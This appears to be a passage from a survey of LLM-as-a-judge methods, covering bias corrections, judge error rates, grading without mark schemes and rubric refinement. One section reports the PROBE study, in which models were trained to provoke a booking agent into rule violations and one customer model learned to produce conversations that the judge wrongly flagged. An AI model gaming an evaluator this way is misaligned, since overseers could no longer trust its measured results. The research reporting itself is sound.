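Here $\bar{y}$ is the violation rate that experts found in the calibration set, and the two $p$ terms are the judge's flag rates on the new cases and on the calibration set. If the judge flags a larger share of the new cases than of the calibration set, the calibration set probably had unusually few violations, so the estimate rises. The weight λ is chosen to minimize the variance. If the judge's verdicts carry little information, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the experts' rate.

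For the contracts, λ is about 0.48, and the methods compare as follows.

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Experts' count on 200 contracts | ±4.2 |
| Correction formula | ±5.3 |
| PPI | ±4.3 |
| PPI++ | ±3.3 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that much of this order holds in general. For yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, the correction formula always gives a wider interval than PPI when the judge is imperfect, and PPI++ does at least as well as either. They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and only 41 to 49 human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the correction formula and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The human votes alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula for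 a proportion, so these judges, with a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, saved no labelling.

There is a limit to what even a good judge can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge can multiply the value of a random set of expert labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-ρ^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. This applies to any method that is unbiased and uses only the yes-or-no verdicts. For the contracts, ρ² is 0.39 and the factor is 1.64, so 200 labels can do the work of about 328.

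They then prove that the factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. For compliance, this limit applies when the judge makes at least as many errors as there are violations and is right at least half the time. The contract judge just meets this condition because its error rate and the violation rate are both 10%. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee savings when violations are rare. A judge that makes half as many errors as there are violations could at best save three labels in four.

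Dorner and colleagues tested 2024 models on a multiple-choice benchmark and on comparisons of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and it was often well below 2. The limit is a theorem, so it also applies to current models. Large savings are most likely on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

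### A policy judge that flags three cases in four

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained language models to pose as customers and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its company's rules. An LLM judge checked for violations of four of the 20 rules, including one that requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any booking. Two authors labelled 208 of the judged cases by hand and disagreed on only one, leaving 207 for checking the judge.

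| | Humans: violation | Humans: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

The judge flagged 77% of the cases and the humans flagged 20%. Sensitivity is 38/42, or 0.905, and specificity is 44/165, or 0.267, so J is only 0.17. The correction gives (0.768 + 0.267 − 1)/0.171, or about 20%, the same as the human rate. This match is guaranteed because the error rates come from the same 207 cases, so it is not evidence that the correction would work on new cases.

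Suppose the judge again flagged 77% of a very large new batch. The corrected rate would be 20% with a margin of 33 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 53%. The rate estimated from the human labels alone, on the 207 cases, has a margin of 5.5 points. PPI++ would avoid the wide interval by giving the judge's verdicts almost no weight, so they would add about as much information as six more human labels.

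A judge this poor should be replaced. Mishra and colleagues rescored their results with fixed program checks for all 20 rules, and the number of rules for which the best customer models exposed violations fell from an apparent 12 to 11.

### Judges that miss errors

Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judge one another's feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the faulty feedback, a pattern the paper calls *agreeableness bias*. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most faulty feedback (53.5%) but also rejected 16% of the valid feedback.

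With faulty feedback as the positive verdict, a typical judge in this study had a sensitivity of at most 0.25 and a specificity of about 0.96. The policy judge in *PROBE* had a sensitivity of 0.905 and a specificity of 0.267. Both have a J of about 0.2, but the first misses most violations, while the second flags most compliant cases. Evaluators therefore need to measure the direction of a judge's errors for each task.

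A judge's agreeableness is easy to overlook when faults are rare. About 7.5% of the labelled feedback was faulty. A judge that caught 25% of the faulty feedback and wrongly rejected 4% of the sound feedback would report a fault rate of 5.6%. That is fairly close to the true rate, although about two-thirds of the judge's rejections would be wrong.

Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, a *minority veto*, rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This caught 31% of the faulty feedback, compared with 19% for a majority vote. Across the six labelled models, its largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback was 2.8 percentage points. The majority vote's largest error was 4.8 points, even after the team had repaired badly formatted judge outputs. Choosing the threshold of four still required human labels, and no voting rule could catch the faults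 that all 14 judges missed, which made up more than a quarter of the total.

Their second remedy applies the equation for the reported rate to all 196 pairings of the 14 judges and 14 writers. A regression estimates the 14 shares of valid feedback and 28 judge error rates that best fit the 196 acceptance rates. Without human labels, it was off by as much as 15.8 points, because a high acceptance rate can result from either good feedback or lenient judges. The team therefore added a penalty for departing from the values that humans had measured. With labels for one model's feedback, the regression did about as well as the best vote. With labels for five models' feedback, its average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

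That last result is good but less impressive than it looks. Five of the six models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback, so guessing each model's rate as the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression also assumes that each judge has the same error rates whichever model wrote the feedback.

### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction formula assumes that the sensitivity and specificity measured on the calibration set hold for the new cases. A small change can cause a large error. Suppose the specificity of the policy judge in *PROBE* falls from 0.267 to 0.22, while its sensitivity and the true violation rate of 20% stay the same. The judge now flags 81% of cases instead of 77%. The old correction still divides by 0.17, so those extra four points raise the estimated violation rate from 20% to 42%.

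Only fresh expert labels could distinguish this from a real rise in violations, because the judge's verdicts would look the same in both cases. A specificity of 0.22 is also within the original estimate's margin of error (about 0.20 to 0.34), so the correction could be this far off even if nothing had changed.

A judge's overall error rates can change with the mix of cases, even if the judge stays the same. In *PROBE*, 65% of the judge's flags were right for a rule about mentioning upgrades, but none were right for the rule about confirming bookings. A new batch with a different mix of rules would probably have a different overall specificity. One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for each kind of case and combine the corrected results, but each kind then needs its own labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of this for judges whose accuracy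 varies across types of output.

The cases can also shift toward ones the judge gets wrong. Mishra and colleagues rewarded their customer models partly for violations that the judge flagged. During one training run, flags for unconfirmed bookings rose from 133 to 302, and the program check confirmed none of them. The customer model had learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly flagged, so an error rate measured before training would not have applied afterwards.

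PPI and PPI++ require stable error rates and a calibration set that resembles a random sample of the new cases, including in its share of violations. Suppose the breach rate in the contracts rises from 10% to 20% and the judge's error rates stay at 10%. The judge now flags 26% of the contracts. The correction formula still gives the correct rate, 20%, but PPI++ with the old labels and the old weight gives 14%. The correction formula is therefore the better choice when only the violation rate has changed and no new labels are available. PPI++ is more precise when experts can label a fresh random sample.

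This portability may not extend from one system to another, so calibrating a judge once and using the same error rates for every system can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a multiple-choice benchmark. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With shared error rates, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The first judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the true gap.

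Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system, and an interval for the difference, before sharing a calibration set. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing, but sharing can still mislead when the interval includes zero. In mathematics, for example, the intervals included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. For close comparisons, each system therefore needs its own expert labels.

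## Grading without the full mark scheme

The corrections in the last two sections adjust a judge's output but leave its instructions unchanged, and those instructions often omit some or all of the rubric. Without the full rubric, a judge's marks on short physics questions are still usually close to an examiner's. But on an economics essay with a private marking checklist, models missed much of what the instructor was looking for.

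### Why criteria stay hidden

The simplest reason a grader may lack the full mark scheme is exam security. Durham University does not distribute the solutions to its physics exams. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) argue that many departments also withhold solutions, so marking without a scheme is a realistic test.

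Teachers also hold criteria back on purpose. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes an economics course where students get a short, general rubric while the instructor marks from a longer private one. The students are supposed to work out for themselves what a good answer needs.

Other criteria have never been written down. According to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, experienced teachers judge an answer's coherence, its use of the subject's language and the quality of its reasoning before they turn to the formal criteria. Even a rubric that looks complete can depend on such judgments. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared an LLM with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. On the quality of students' solutions, the graduate assistants agreed with the undergraduates 87% of the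 time and with the LLM 67% of the time. The LLM often found real mistakes but graded them more harshly, probably because the rubric left graders to decide whether an error was major or minor.

### What a judge uses instead

A judge without a scheme can solve the problem itself and compare the answer with its own solution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested this on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each marked from 0 to 7. The team took correct solutions and planted errors that matched particular deductions in the mark scheme. Two experts agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.76, but none of the 14 models tested got above 0.53 when given only the problem and the solution. Models better at Olympiad problems should do better at this, but solving a problem does not show how many of the seven marks to deduct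 for a missing step.

A judge can also rely on general signs of good work, such as a clear layout and a plausible result, but this tends to make it mark proofs too leniently. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had six models mark proofs from 0 to 7 with no reference solution or mark scheme. All six marked too high, by between 0.9 and 2.6 marks on average. They also ranked the proofs less accurately than they did with a scheme, and subtracting a fixed amount from every mark cannot correct the ranking. However, blind judges marked short physics essays at Durham far too harshly.

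If the prompt contains a reference solution, the judge relies on it. In the proof-based course, the LLM sometimes compared a student's work directly with the instructor's solution and gave it a lower grade because the approach was different. A reference can also make a weak model's grading worse. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with the Olympiad experts when they had no reference or scheme, and Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference and made things up.

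Adding the reference and the scheme raised QWK by only 0.06 on average across all the models. The design of the test may partly explain this small gain. Each flawed solution was a correct one with some steps altered, so it would match the reference in most places, and a judge that compared the two loosely could easily miss the error.

### University physics, marked blind

Yeadon and colleagues used 771 questions from Durham physics exams set between 2018 and 2022, ranging from first-year foundations to theoretical astrophysics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had answered these for an earlier study, and the 22 people who set the questions had marked the answers. Five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) then marked the same answers without being given solutions. The team averaged the five models' marks to get a committee mark.

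The committee's average error was 0.216 of the available marks, or about one mark on a five-mark question. Its rank correlation with the question setters was 0.696. Averaging gained little over Claude alone, which had a slightly smaller error (0.202) and nearly the same rank correlation (0.690). Errors were larger on questions worth more marks, which usually require several steps of working, but the number of marks explained only about a fifth of the variation in error.

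These figures probably slightly understate how well the judges grade, because only one person marked each answer. As with the bioscience essays, any inconsistency in that person's marking counts against the judge.

### A right solution and a wrong one

The next experiment used 1,151 questions with published solutions, from GCSE and A-level papers and university textbooks. Most were worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers, and three people from Durham marked them using the question and the reference answer. The majority mark became the expert label.

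The five models marked every answer once blind, once with the official solution and once with a corrupted one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the corrupted solutions by changing each official answer in one obvious way, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main value or making it ten times too large or small. The committee's results were as follows.

| What the judges had | Average error, as a share of available marks | Rank correlation | QWK |
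|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 0.127 | 0.849 | 0.867 |
| Official solution as well | 0.083 | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Corrupted solution as well | 0.316 | 0.772 | 0.758 |

For comparison, the human markers differed from their majority vote by 0.051 on average. This understates their disagreement, because each marker's own vote counted toward the majority.

The official solution reduced every model's error, but only by helping the models catch wrong answers. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the committee's error was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it. On the other 499, the averages imply that the error fell from about 0.19 to 0.08. With the solution, the number of answers that humans had marked zero but all five models gave full marks fell from 13 to two, while the number of fully correct answers that all five marked zero rose from nine to 12.

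Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the blind judges accepted wrong answers because they looked plausible. The two examples they print suggest more narrowly that the judges accepted reasonable calculations based on the wrong assumption. The official solutions would have shown them which assumption the setter had made. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated the force of the water, about 4.2 million newtons, but the official solution adds air pressure and gets 28 million. The other asks how much water a man must evaporate to lose 1,500 kilocalories. GPT-3.5's answer of 2.76 kg is about right for boiling water, while the official 2.59 kg fits evaporation at body temperature.

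However, a solution doesn't show how much leeway to allow. Even with the official solution, all five models gave full marks to an answer that was for the force on the wrong part of a jug and was 2% too high as a result. In another case, all five rejected 9.361 yards, which the humans accepted as equivalent to the official 9.4.

The corrupted solutions made every model less accurate than it had been with no solution. On five questions worth more than one mark, all five models gave zero to an answer that the humans had marked fully correct. This was partly due to the prompt, which instructed the models to mark strictly by comparison with the solution whenever one was included. The experiment therefore shows that models will follow a wrong answer key when told to use it, but it is weaker evidence about models asked to check the key first.

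Rank correlation was less affected, at 0.772, which the team takes as a sign that the judges could still tell good answers from bad. But each question in this set had only one answer, so the correlation compares answers to different questions. In a real exam, a wrong key would apply to every student who attempted that question, and those who answered correctly would lose marks.

Supplying a solution is still worthwhile if most solutions are right. By the committee's averages, it reduces the overall error as long as fewer than about 19% of the solutions are wrong:

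$$\frac{0.127 - 0.083}{0.316 - 0.083} \approx 0.19$$

This assumes that real mistakes in answer keys do as much damage as the planted ones. A published key should be well under that limit, but one written by a weak model might not be.

Because language models wrote all the answers, these results do not show how well the judges would mark students. A student may use a method taught in the course, leave the working half finished or make mistakes that GPT-3.5 would not. Another model's writing may also be easier for the judges to interpret, and the team treats its results as an upper bound on real performance. On the Durham essays, which included both AI and human work, the judges gave the AI work slightly lower marks. This is some evidence against a bias towards AI writing, but it does not show whether the judges would interpret students' physics mistakes correctly. All the answers were also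 typed, while many physics exams are handwritten.

### Plots with only a general scale

The Durham team also tested judges on 1,400 scientific plots from a laboratory skills course, 14 from each of 100 submissions. The submissions came from both students and AI. The course had no specific mark scheme for the plots. Three human markers scored each plot from 0 (blank, irrelevant or unreadable) to 5 (scientifically correct and clear, with sensible axes, units and labels), and the models used the same scale.

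| Judge | Rank correlation | QWK | Average error, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.802 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.881 | 0.926 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.838 | 0.725 | 7.1 |

Pairs of human markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks on average, so Gemini was about as close to the humans as they were to one another. Claude ranked the plots better than Gemini did, but its marks were further from the human scale. Rescaling can often reduce this kind of error.

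The judges had two advantages here. They saw the notebook that led up to each plot, while the humans saw only the finished submission. The quality of the work also varied widely. AI-generated submissions averaged 40.7 out of 70 and student ones 64.3, so a judge could get a fairly high correlation just by separating the two groups. Still, the judges needed no detailed scheme to recognise a missing label or an unsuitable scale. Scientists widely share these standards, and a judge can check them by looking at the plot.

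### Removing the rubric piece by piece

The physics experiments varied the solution but never supplied a full mark scheme. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) started with complete rubrics and removed parts of them. The main study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote the answers and then marked them. For 12 of the questions, Lin repeated the marking twice, first without the criteria and level descriptions and then without the official answer as well.

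Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, which raised marks by only 1.6% of the total available. With neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and marks rose by 7.4%. The average mark for the official answers themselves dropped from almost full marks to 95.7%.

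Removing the official answer affected some questions more than others. Lin measured the spread between the judges' marks for different writers' answers on the five questions where the full rubric had separated them clearly. A mathematics question and a civics question kept all of that spread, because the judges could work out the answer themselves. On the questions that the judges could check only against the key, the spread fell to 30 to 36% of what it had been under the full rubric. Reasoning effort had made almost no difference to the marks when the judges had the rubric, but without the answer key, judges that reasoned more stayed closer to the marks given under the full rubric.

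Lin's result seems to imply that the criteria are unnecessary once a judge has the official answer. Ma and colleagues found otherwise. They collected 435 proofs that AI models had written for 145 competition problems, and experts marked them out of seven. The judges then marked the same proofs with different materials. Their average errors, in marks, included these:

| What the judge had | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
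|---|---|---|---|
| Mark scheme and reference solution | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Mark scheme only | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Reference solution only | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.91 |
| Neither | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.11 |

For all six models in the study, the mark scheme helped more than the reference solution. Five of them had slightly lower error with the scheme alone than with both, though the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

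Lin had no human marks, so the experiment shows how far the judges agreed with one another, not whether an examiner would agree with them. Ma and colleagues compared the judges with experts who had marked from the same schemes. A judge with the scheme therefore knew how the experts were supposed to divide the seven marks, which a reference solution does not show.

The schemes also contained much of the solution. One example gives two marks for a particular counting argument and two more for proving a lemma, so a judge given only the scheme would still know the main steps of the proof. Together, the studies suggest that a judge needs the correct answer and, on questions with partial credit, also needs to know how the marks are divided.

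### A public rubric and a private one

*ExpertLongBench* tests models on an assignment where the instructor's private rubric is much more detailed than the public one. Students in Economics 101 at the University of Michigan wrote a letter about a rise in San Francisco's minimum wage that could lead firms to automate. They had to argue against either a tax or a ban on automation. The public rubric covered economic understanding, critical thinking and a suitable tone for the reader. The private one had 20 specific items, such as whether the student explained that the new minimum wage was a binding price floor and discussed all three affected markets.

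Ruan and colleagues gave 11 models the public rubric and the concepts the course had covered, and asked for feedback on 100 essays. They converted each model's feedback into yes-or-no answers on the private items and compared these with the instructor's feedback. They scored each model by F1, which combines how much of the model's feedback matched the instructor's with how much of the instructor's feedback the model covered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 35.0 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 29.9, and the weakest model scored 9.7.

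All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. Knowing more economics would help with the binding price floor, which any economist might look for, but not much with items that reflect how this course was taught. For example, the rubric requires students to call automation and labour "substitutes in consumption", while economists usually describe workers and machines as substitutes in production. Another item requires the essay to state that firms have *lower* production costs after the minimum wage rises, although the rubric elsewhere refers to higher input prices. This may be a mistake in the rubric, but a judge trying to match the instructor's marks could not have predicted it.

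The low scores cannot all be due to the hidden criteria. Ruan and colleagues did not repeat the test with the private rubric in the prompt, so nobody knows how much higher the models would have scored. The labels also include only the faults the instructor chose to mention, so a model that pointed out any other fault would be marked wrong. The team picked the essays with the longest feedback, and these probably had more faults than usual.

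The closest thing to a control is another task in the benchmark, in which models write a statement of facts for a legal case. Adding the full marking rubric to the prompt raised GPT-4o's F1 from 6.2 to 32.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 7.9 to 28.6. That task tests writing rather than grading, but the gains show that these models did not infer the experts' criteria without the rubric.

### When a judge can reconstruct the scheme

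A judge doesn't need the mark scheme when it can work out the right answer and that answer largely determines the mark, as in most one-mark physics questions. It also doesn't need the scheme when the standards are common knowledge and easy to check, as with the plots.

Blind marking is less reliable when the scheme contains choices that someone else could reasonably have made differently. Examiners choose how to split seven marks across a proof and how much rounding to accept, and the economics instructor chose which terms students should use. A stronger judge may guess some of these choices correctly, but it cannot derive them from the subject. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, finds that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between automatic and human graders the most.

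The remedy depends on why the scheme is missing. If security is the only obstacle, running the judge inside the exam board's own systems with the official answers would probably remove much of the error. If the experts never wrote their criteria down, someone has to reconstruct them.

Xu and colleagues generate marking criteria from public documents. Their system marks practice answers for the Higher School Certificate, the school-leaving qualification in New South Wales. It matches each question to the syllabus and looks up the official definitions of instruction words. It then combines these with descriptions of each performance band to write marking criteria for that question. The definitions include some expectations that a grader might otherwise miss, such as that an answer to an "explain" question must link causes to effects. In a preliminary evaluation, the system's marks were comparable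 to those of human tutors.

Examples of marked work can help too. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark based on detective cases, tested several ways of grading answers automatically. Withholding the case solution lowered exact agreement with human graders only from 86.5% to 85.5%. Human graders agreed exactly with each other 88.6% of the time. The best method overall had an LLM write a rubric from the question, a model answer and some marking examples, also without the case solution.

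Models do less well when they have only a description of the task. Ruan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write checklists for three tasks that already had expert ones. GPT-4o's checklists left out important expert items, and 16 of their 49 items were too subjective for different graders to apply consistently. For chemistry, the missing items included a molecule's conjugate acid and base, which GPT-4o had little reason to include based on a general description of the task.

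## Inferring unwritten criteria from expert marks

The marks experts give are evidence of their criteria, even when they cannot say exactly what those criteria are. We can try to infer the criteria by finding rules that give the same answers the same marks. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes a version of this used in psychology, called *policy capturing*, in which people judge a series of invented cases with varying features and a regression estimates how much each feature influenced their judgments.

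For an LLM judge, the evidence of experts' unwritten criteria is usually ordinary work they have marked. Regression can estimate how much weight the experts give each known criterion. If the criteria are unknown, a language model can draft a rubric and revise it wherever its marks differ from the experts'. An evaluator can also put marked examples in the judge's prompt instead of a rubric.

### Recovering the weights

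Sometimes the criteria are written down but their point values are not. A judge may then just count criteria. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six open-weight models how two responses compared on each of five criteria. The models were supposed to name no winner if each response was better on at least one criterion, but they named one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. Whenever a model chose the same response after the team swapped the order, that response led on more criteria. Counting gives the wrong total if examiners value one criterion twice as much as another.

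The chemistry data that Rao and Callison-Burch used record each student's total and the criteria the student met, but not the points per criterion. They inferred the points by least squares, separately for each question:

$$\text{Score}_i - \text{Adjustment}_i = \sum_j w_j\,c_{ij}$$

$c_{ij}$ is 1 if student $i$ met criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the criterion's unknown weight, and the adjustment is any manual change by the teaching assistant who marked the script. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in marks that the weights explain.

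| Question | Students | Criteria | $R^2$ | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionization energies | 327 | 8 | 0.994 | 0.95 to 1.97 |
| Light absorption | 317 | 6 | 0.986 | 0.96 to 2.04 |
| Hybrid orbitals | 298 | 7 | 0.542 | 1.00 to 2.00 |
| Multiple proportions | 298 | 6 | 0.985 | 0.98 to 2.00 |

All the weights are close to 1 or 2, so the original scheme almost certainly gave one or two points per criterion.

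The poor fit on hybrid orbitals comes mainly from a second way of marking. The assistants marked 13 students' answers as a whole and gave them full marks without ticking any criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch also blame manual adjustments to 51 scripts, but the equation already subtracts those. Going by the spread of scores they report, the 13 scripts alone would bring $R^2$ down to about 0.5. The weights were still right, because an answer that meets no criteria has no influence on them in an equation without a constant.

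Inferred weights can also miss a grading rule even when $R^2$ is high. The ionization question gives two points for a full explanation of one relationship and one point for a partial explanation. Meeting all eight criteria would earn 8.9 points by the inferred weights, but no student scored above 7.9. The assistants probably never gave an answer credit for both explanations. In one test run, the judge agreed with them on the partial explanation in only 5 of 32 answers. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to generosity with partial credit, but a judge would make the same errors if it also counted every full explanation as a partial one.

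Regression can only weigh criteria that someone has already listed. Here it also had the assistants' own verdict on each criterion, whereas a judge using the weights has to supply its own verdicts. Pan and colleagues tested such a substitution on human ratings of chatbot answers. When they predicted each rater's preferred answer from that rater's own scores on the separate criteria, they were wrong in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. The error rate rose to 28.8% when they applied the same decision rule to other raters' average scores.

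### Drafting a rubric and revising it

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, start without any list of criteria. Their method repeats five steps:

1. The judge, a small model called Qwen3.5-9B, writes a rubric for the question by following general instructions.
2. It marks about 100 answers with that rubric and gives a short reason for each mark.
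3. A program compares these marks with the human ones.
4. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the errors, groups them by cause and revises the instructions.
5. The judge writes a new rubric from the revised instructions and marks a separate validation set. The revision is kept only if QWK rises.

The loop stops after three rejected revisions in a row. The instructions must not mention the question's subject matter, so that they can be reused for other questions.

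The team tried this on ten short-answer questions from a public collection of 17,043 marked school answers, using three sets of starting instructions for each question. Of the 30 runs, 27 improved on their starting point, and 21 ended with higher agreement than the expert rubric supplied with the data. The held-out results below are averages over the ten questions.

| Rubric | Average QWK |
|---|---|
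| None | 0.49 |
| The judge's first draft | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| The experts' rubric | 0.55 |
| The judge's rubric after the loop | 0.57 to 0.62 |

The judge's first drafts of the rubric were worse than no rubric, so the improvement came from the human marks and the stronger model's analysis of them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

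Most runs of the loop took three to seven rounds, which requires roughly 500 to 1,000 marked answers per question, including the validation set. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, used 200 essays and had the model edit the rubric directly. A rubric refined from one line that only asked for a score from 1 to 6 reached a QWK of 0.48 on one set of school essays, compared with 0.26 for the official rubric. On essays from an English-language test, it reached 0.64, compared with 0.58. The refined rubrics contained more explicit rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". Refinement helped four of the five models on the school essays but only two on the language test.

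Some of these gains may owe little to better criteria. If a judge is too harsh, a revision that makes it more generous will raise QWK, much as adding a few marks to every score would. Neither team compared its loop with a simple offset fitted to the same labels, so the share of the gain that comes from better criteria is unknown.

Instructions learned on one question beat the starting instructions for a new question in 62 to 76% of transfers. But they matched the instructions learned on the new question itself in only 3 to 27% of cases, depending on the starting instructions, so much of what the loop learned was specific to one question.

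Marked answers may also fail to explain a technical term in a rubric. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) let the model ask about unclear terms. A grading expert answered the questions the model ranked highest, and another model answered the rest. On six questions about mathematics teaching, average accuracy was 62% with a plain prompt, 80% with an automatic revision loop, and 82% when the model could also ask questions. The last gain is about seven more correct marks out of some 275, so it is weak evidence for asking an expert.

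### When a rubric written for people misleads a model

On four of the ten short-answer questions, Wang and colleagues got lower agreement with the expert rubric than with no rubric.

| Question | No rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.317 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| 9 | 0.591 | 0.563 |

Only question 3 shows a large drop. Question 5 shows almost no difference, and the gap on question 9 is smaller than the change in the expert rubric's own score when the team split the data differently. On the other six questions the expert rubric helped, by as much as 0.21. All the results come from one small judge.

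Still, such rubrics can do harm, perhaps because they use phrases such as "a thoughtful and thorough examination of the text" without saying how thorough an answer has to be. Examiners learn this during standardisation, but a model that gets only the phrase has to set its own threshold, which may be worse than its ordinary sense of a good answer. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists subjective terms with no observable definition, such as "clear" and "appropriate", among the causes of inconsistent grading. The rubrics from Wang and colleagues' loop instead defined each required element and the boundaries between scores. Wang and colleagues cite *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, as further evidence that models agree better with people when the models use detailed checklists.

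More precise criteria can also make grading worse. On Question 4, markers judge how critical a stance the student takes, which is a matter of degree. Two of the three sets of starting instructions had the judge list and count key elements, and the loop made both worse on this question. In one of these runs, the number of answers that deserved 0 but got 1 fell from 51 to 9, while the number that deserved 1 but got 0 rose from 11 to 82. The third set, a single sentence that did not mention counting, gave the best result on the question, 0.598.

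Other studies support keeping expert rubrics if they are specific enough. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested whether models could tell a physician's answer to a health question from a deliberately poor one. Models did better with criteria that physicians had written for that question than with general criteria or none. General criteria often gave both answers the same score. The test was fairly easy, because the poor answers followed criteria for unrelated questions.

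### Examples in place of rules

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts for moderating posts from the social network Bluesky, one based on rules and the other on examples. The first contained the platform's label definitions, the principles behind them and detailed enforcement rules. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed rules came from the company that runs its automatic labelling. The second contained the platform's past decisions on ten posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts.

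Two of the researchers labelled every test post, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the results on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, with "unsafe" as the positive verdict. The examples here were the most typical posts for each label.

| Model | Guidance | Share of flags that were right | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Rules | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
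| Gemma 4 | Rules | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Rules | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The two approaches performed almost equally with the best model. The other two models caught more violations when given examples but also raised more false alarms, a difference that mostly doesn't show up in F1. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, so each sensitivity figure depends on fewer than 30 posts.

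The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Picking the past violations most similar to the post under review gave poor results because the models flagged too many posts, often as rude. With this method, a harmless post appears next to dozens of similar posts that all broke a rule. Gemma 4 also ran more than six times slower with examples, and Gemini 3.5 cost 2.7 times as much.

This comparison slightly favours the rules, because the examples reflect Bluesky's decisions while the test labels reflect the researchers' reading of its policy. The researchers judged that 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe. Expert moderators labelled none of the test posts, so it is also uncertain how well either approach would match their judgments.

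*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models graded bioinformatics coursework too strictly when given only the rubric and too generously when given only examples. Using both gave a better balance but hardly changed accuracy. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025), adding a seven-item rubric to a prompt that already included five similar graded answers significantly raised GPT-4o's accuracy on two proof questions.

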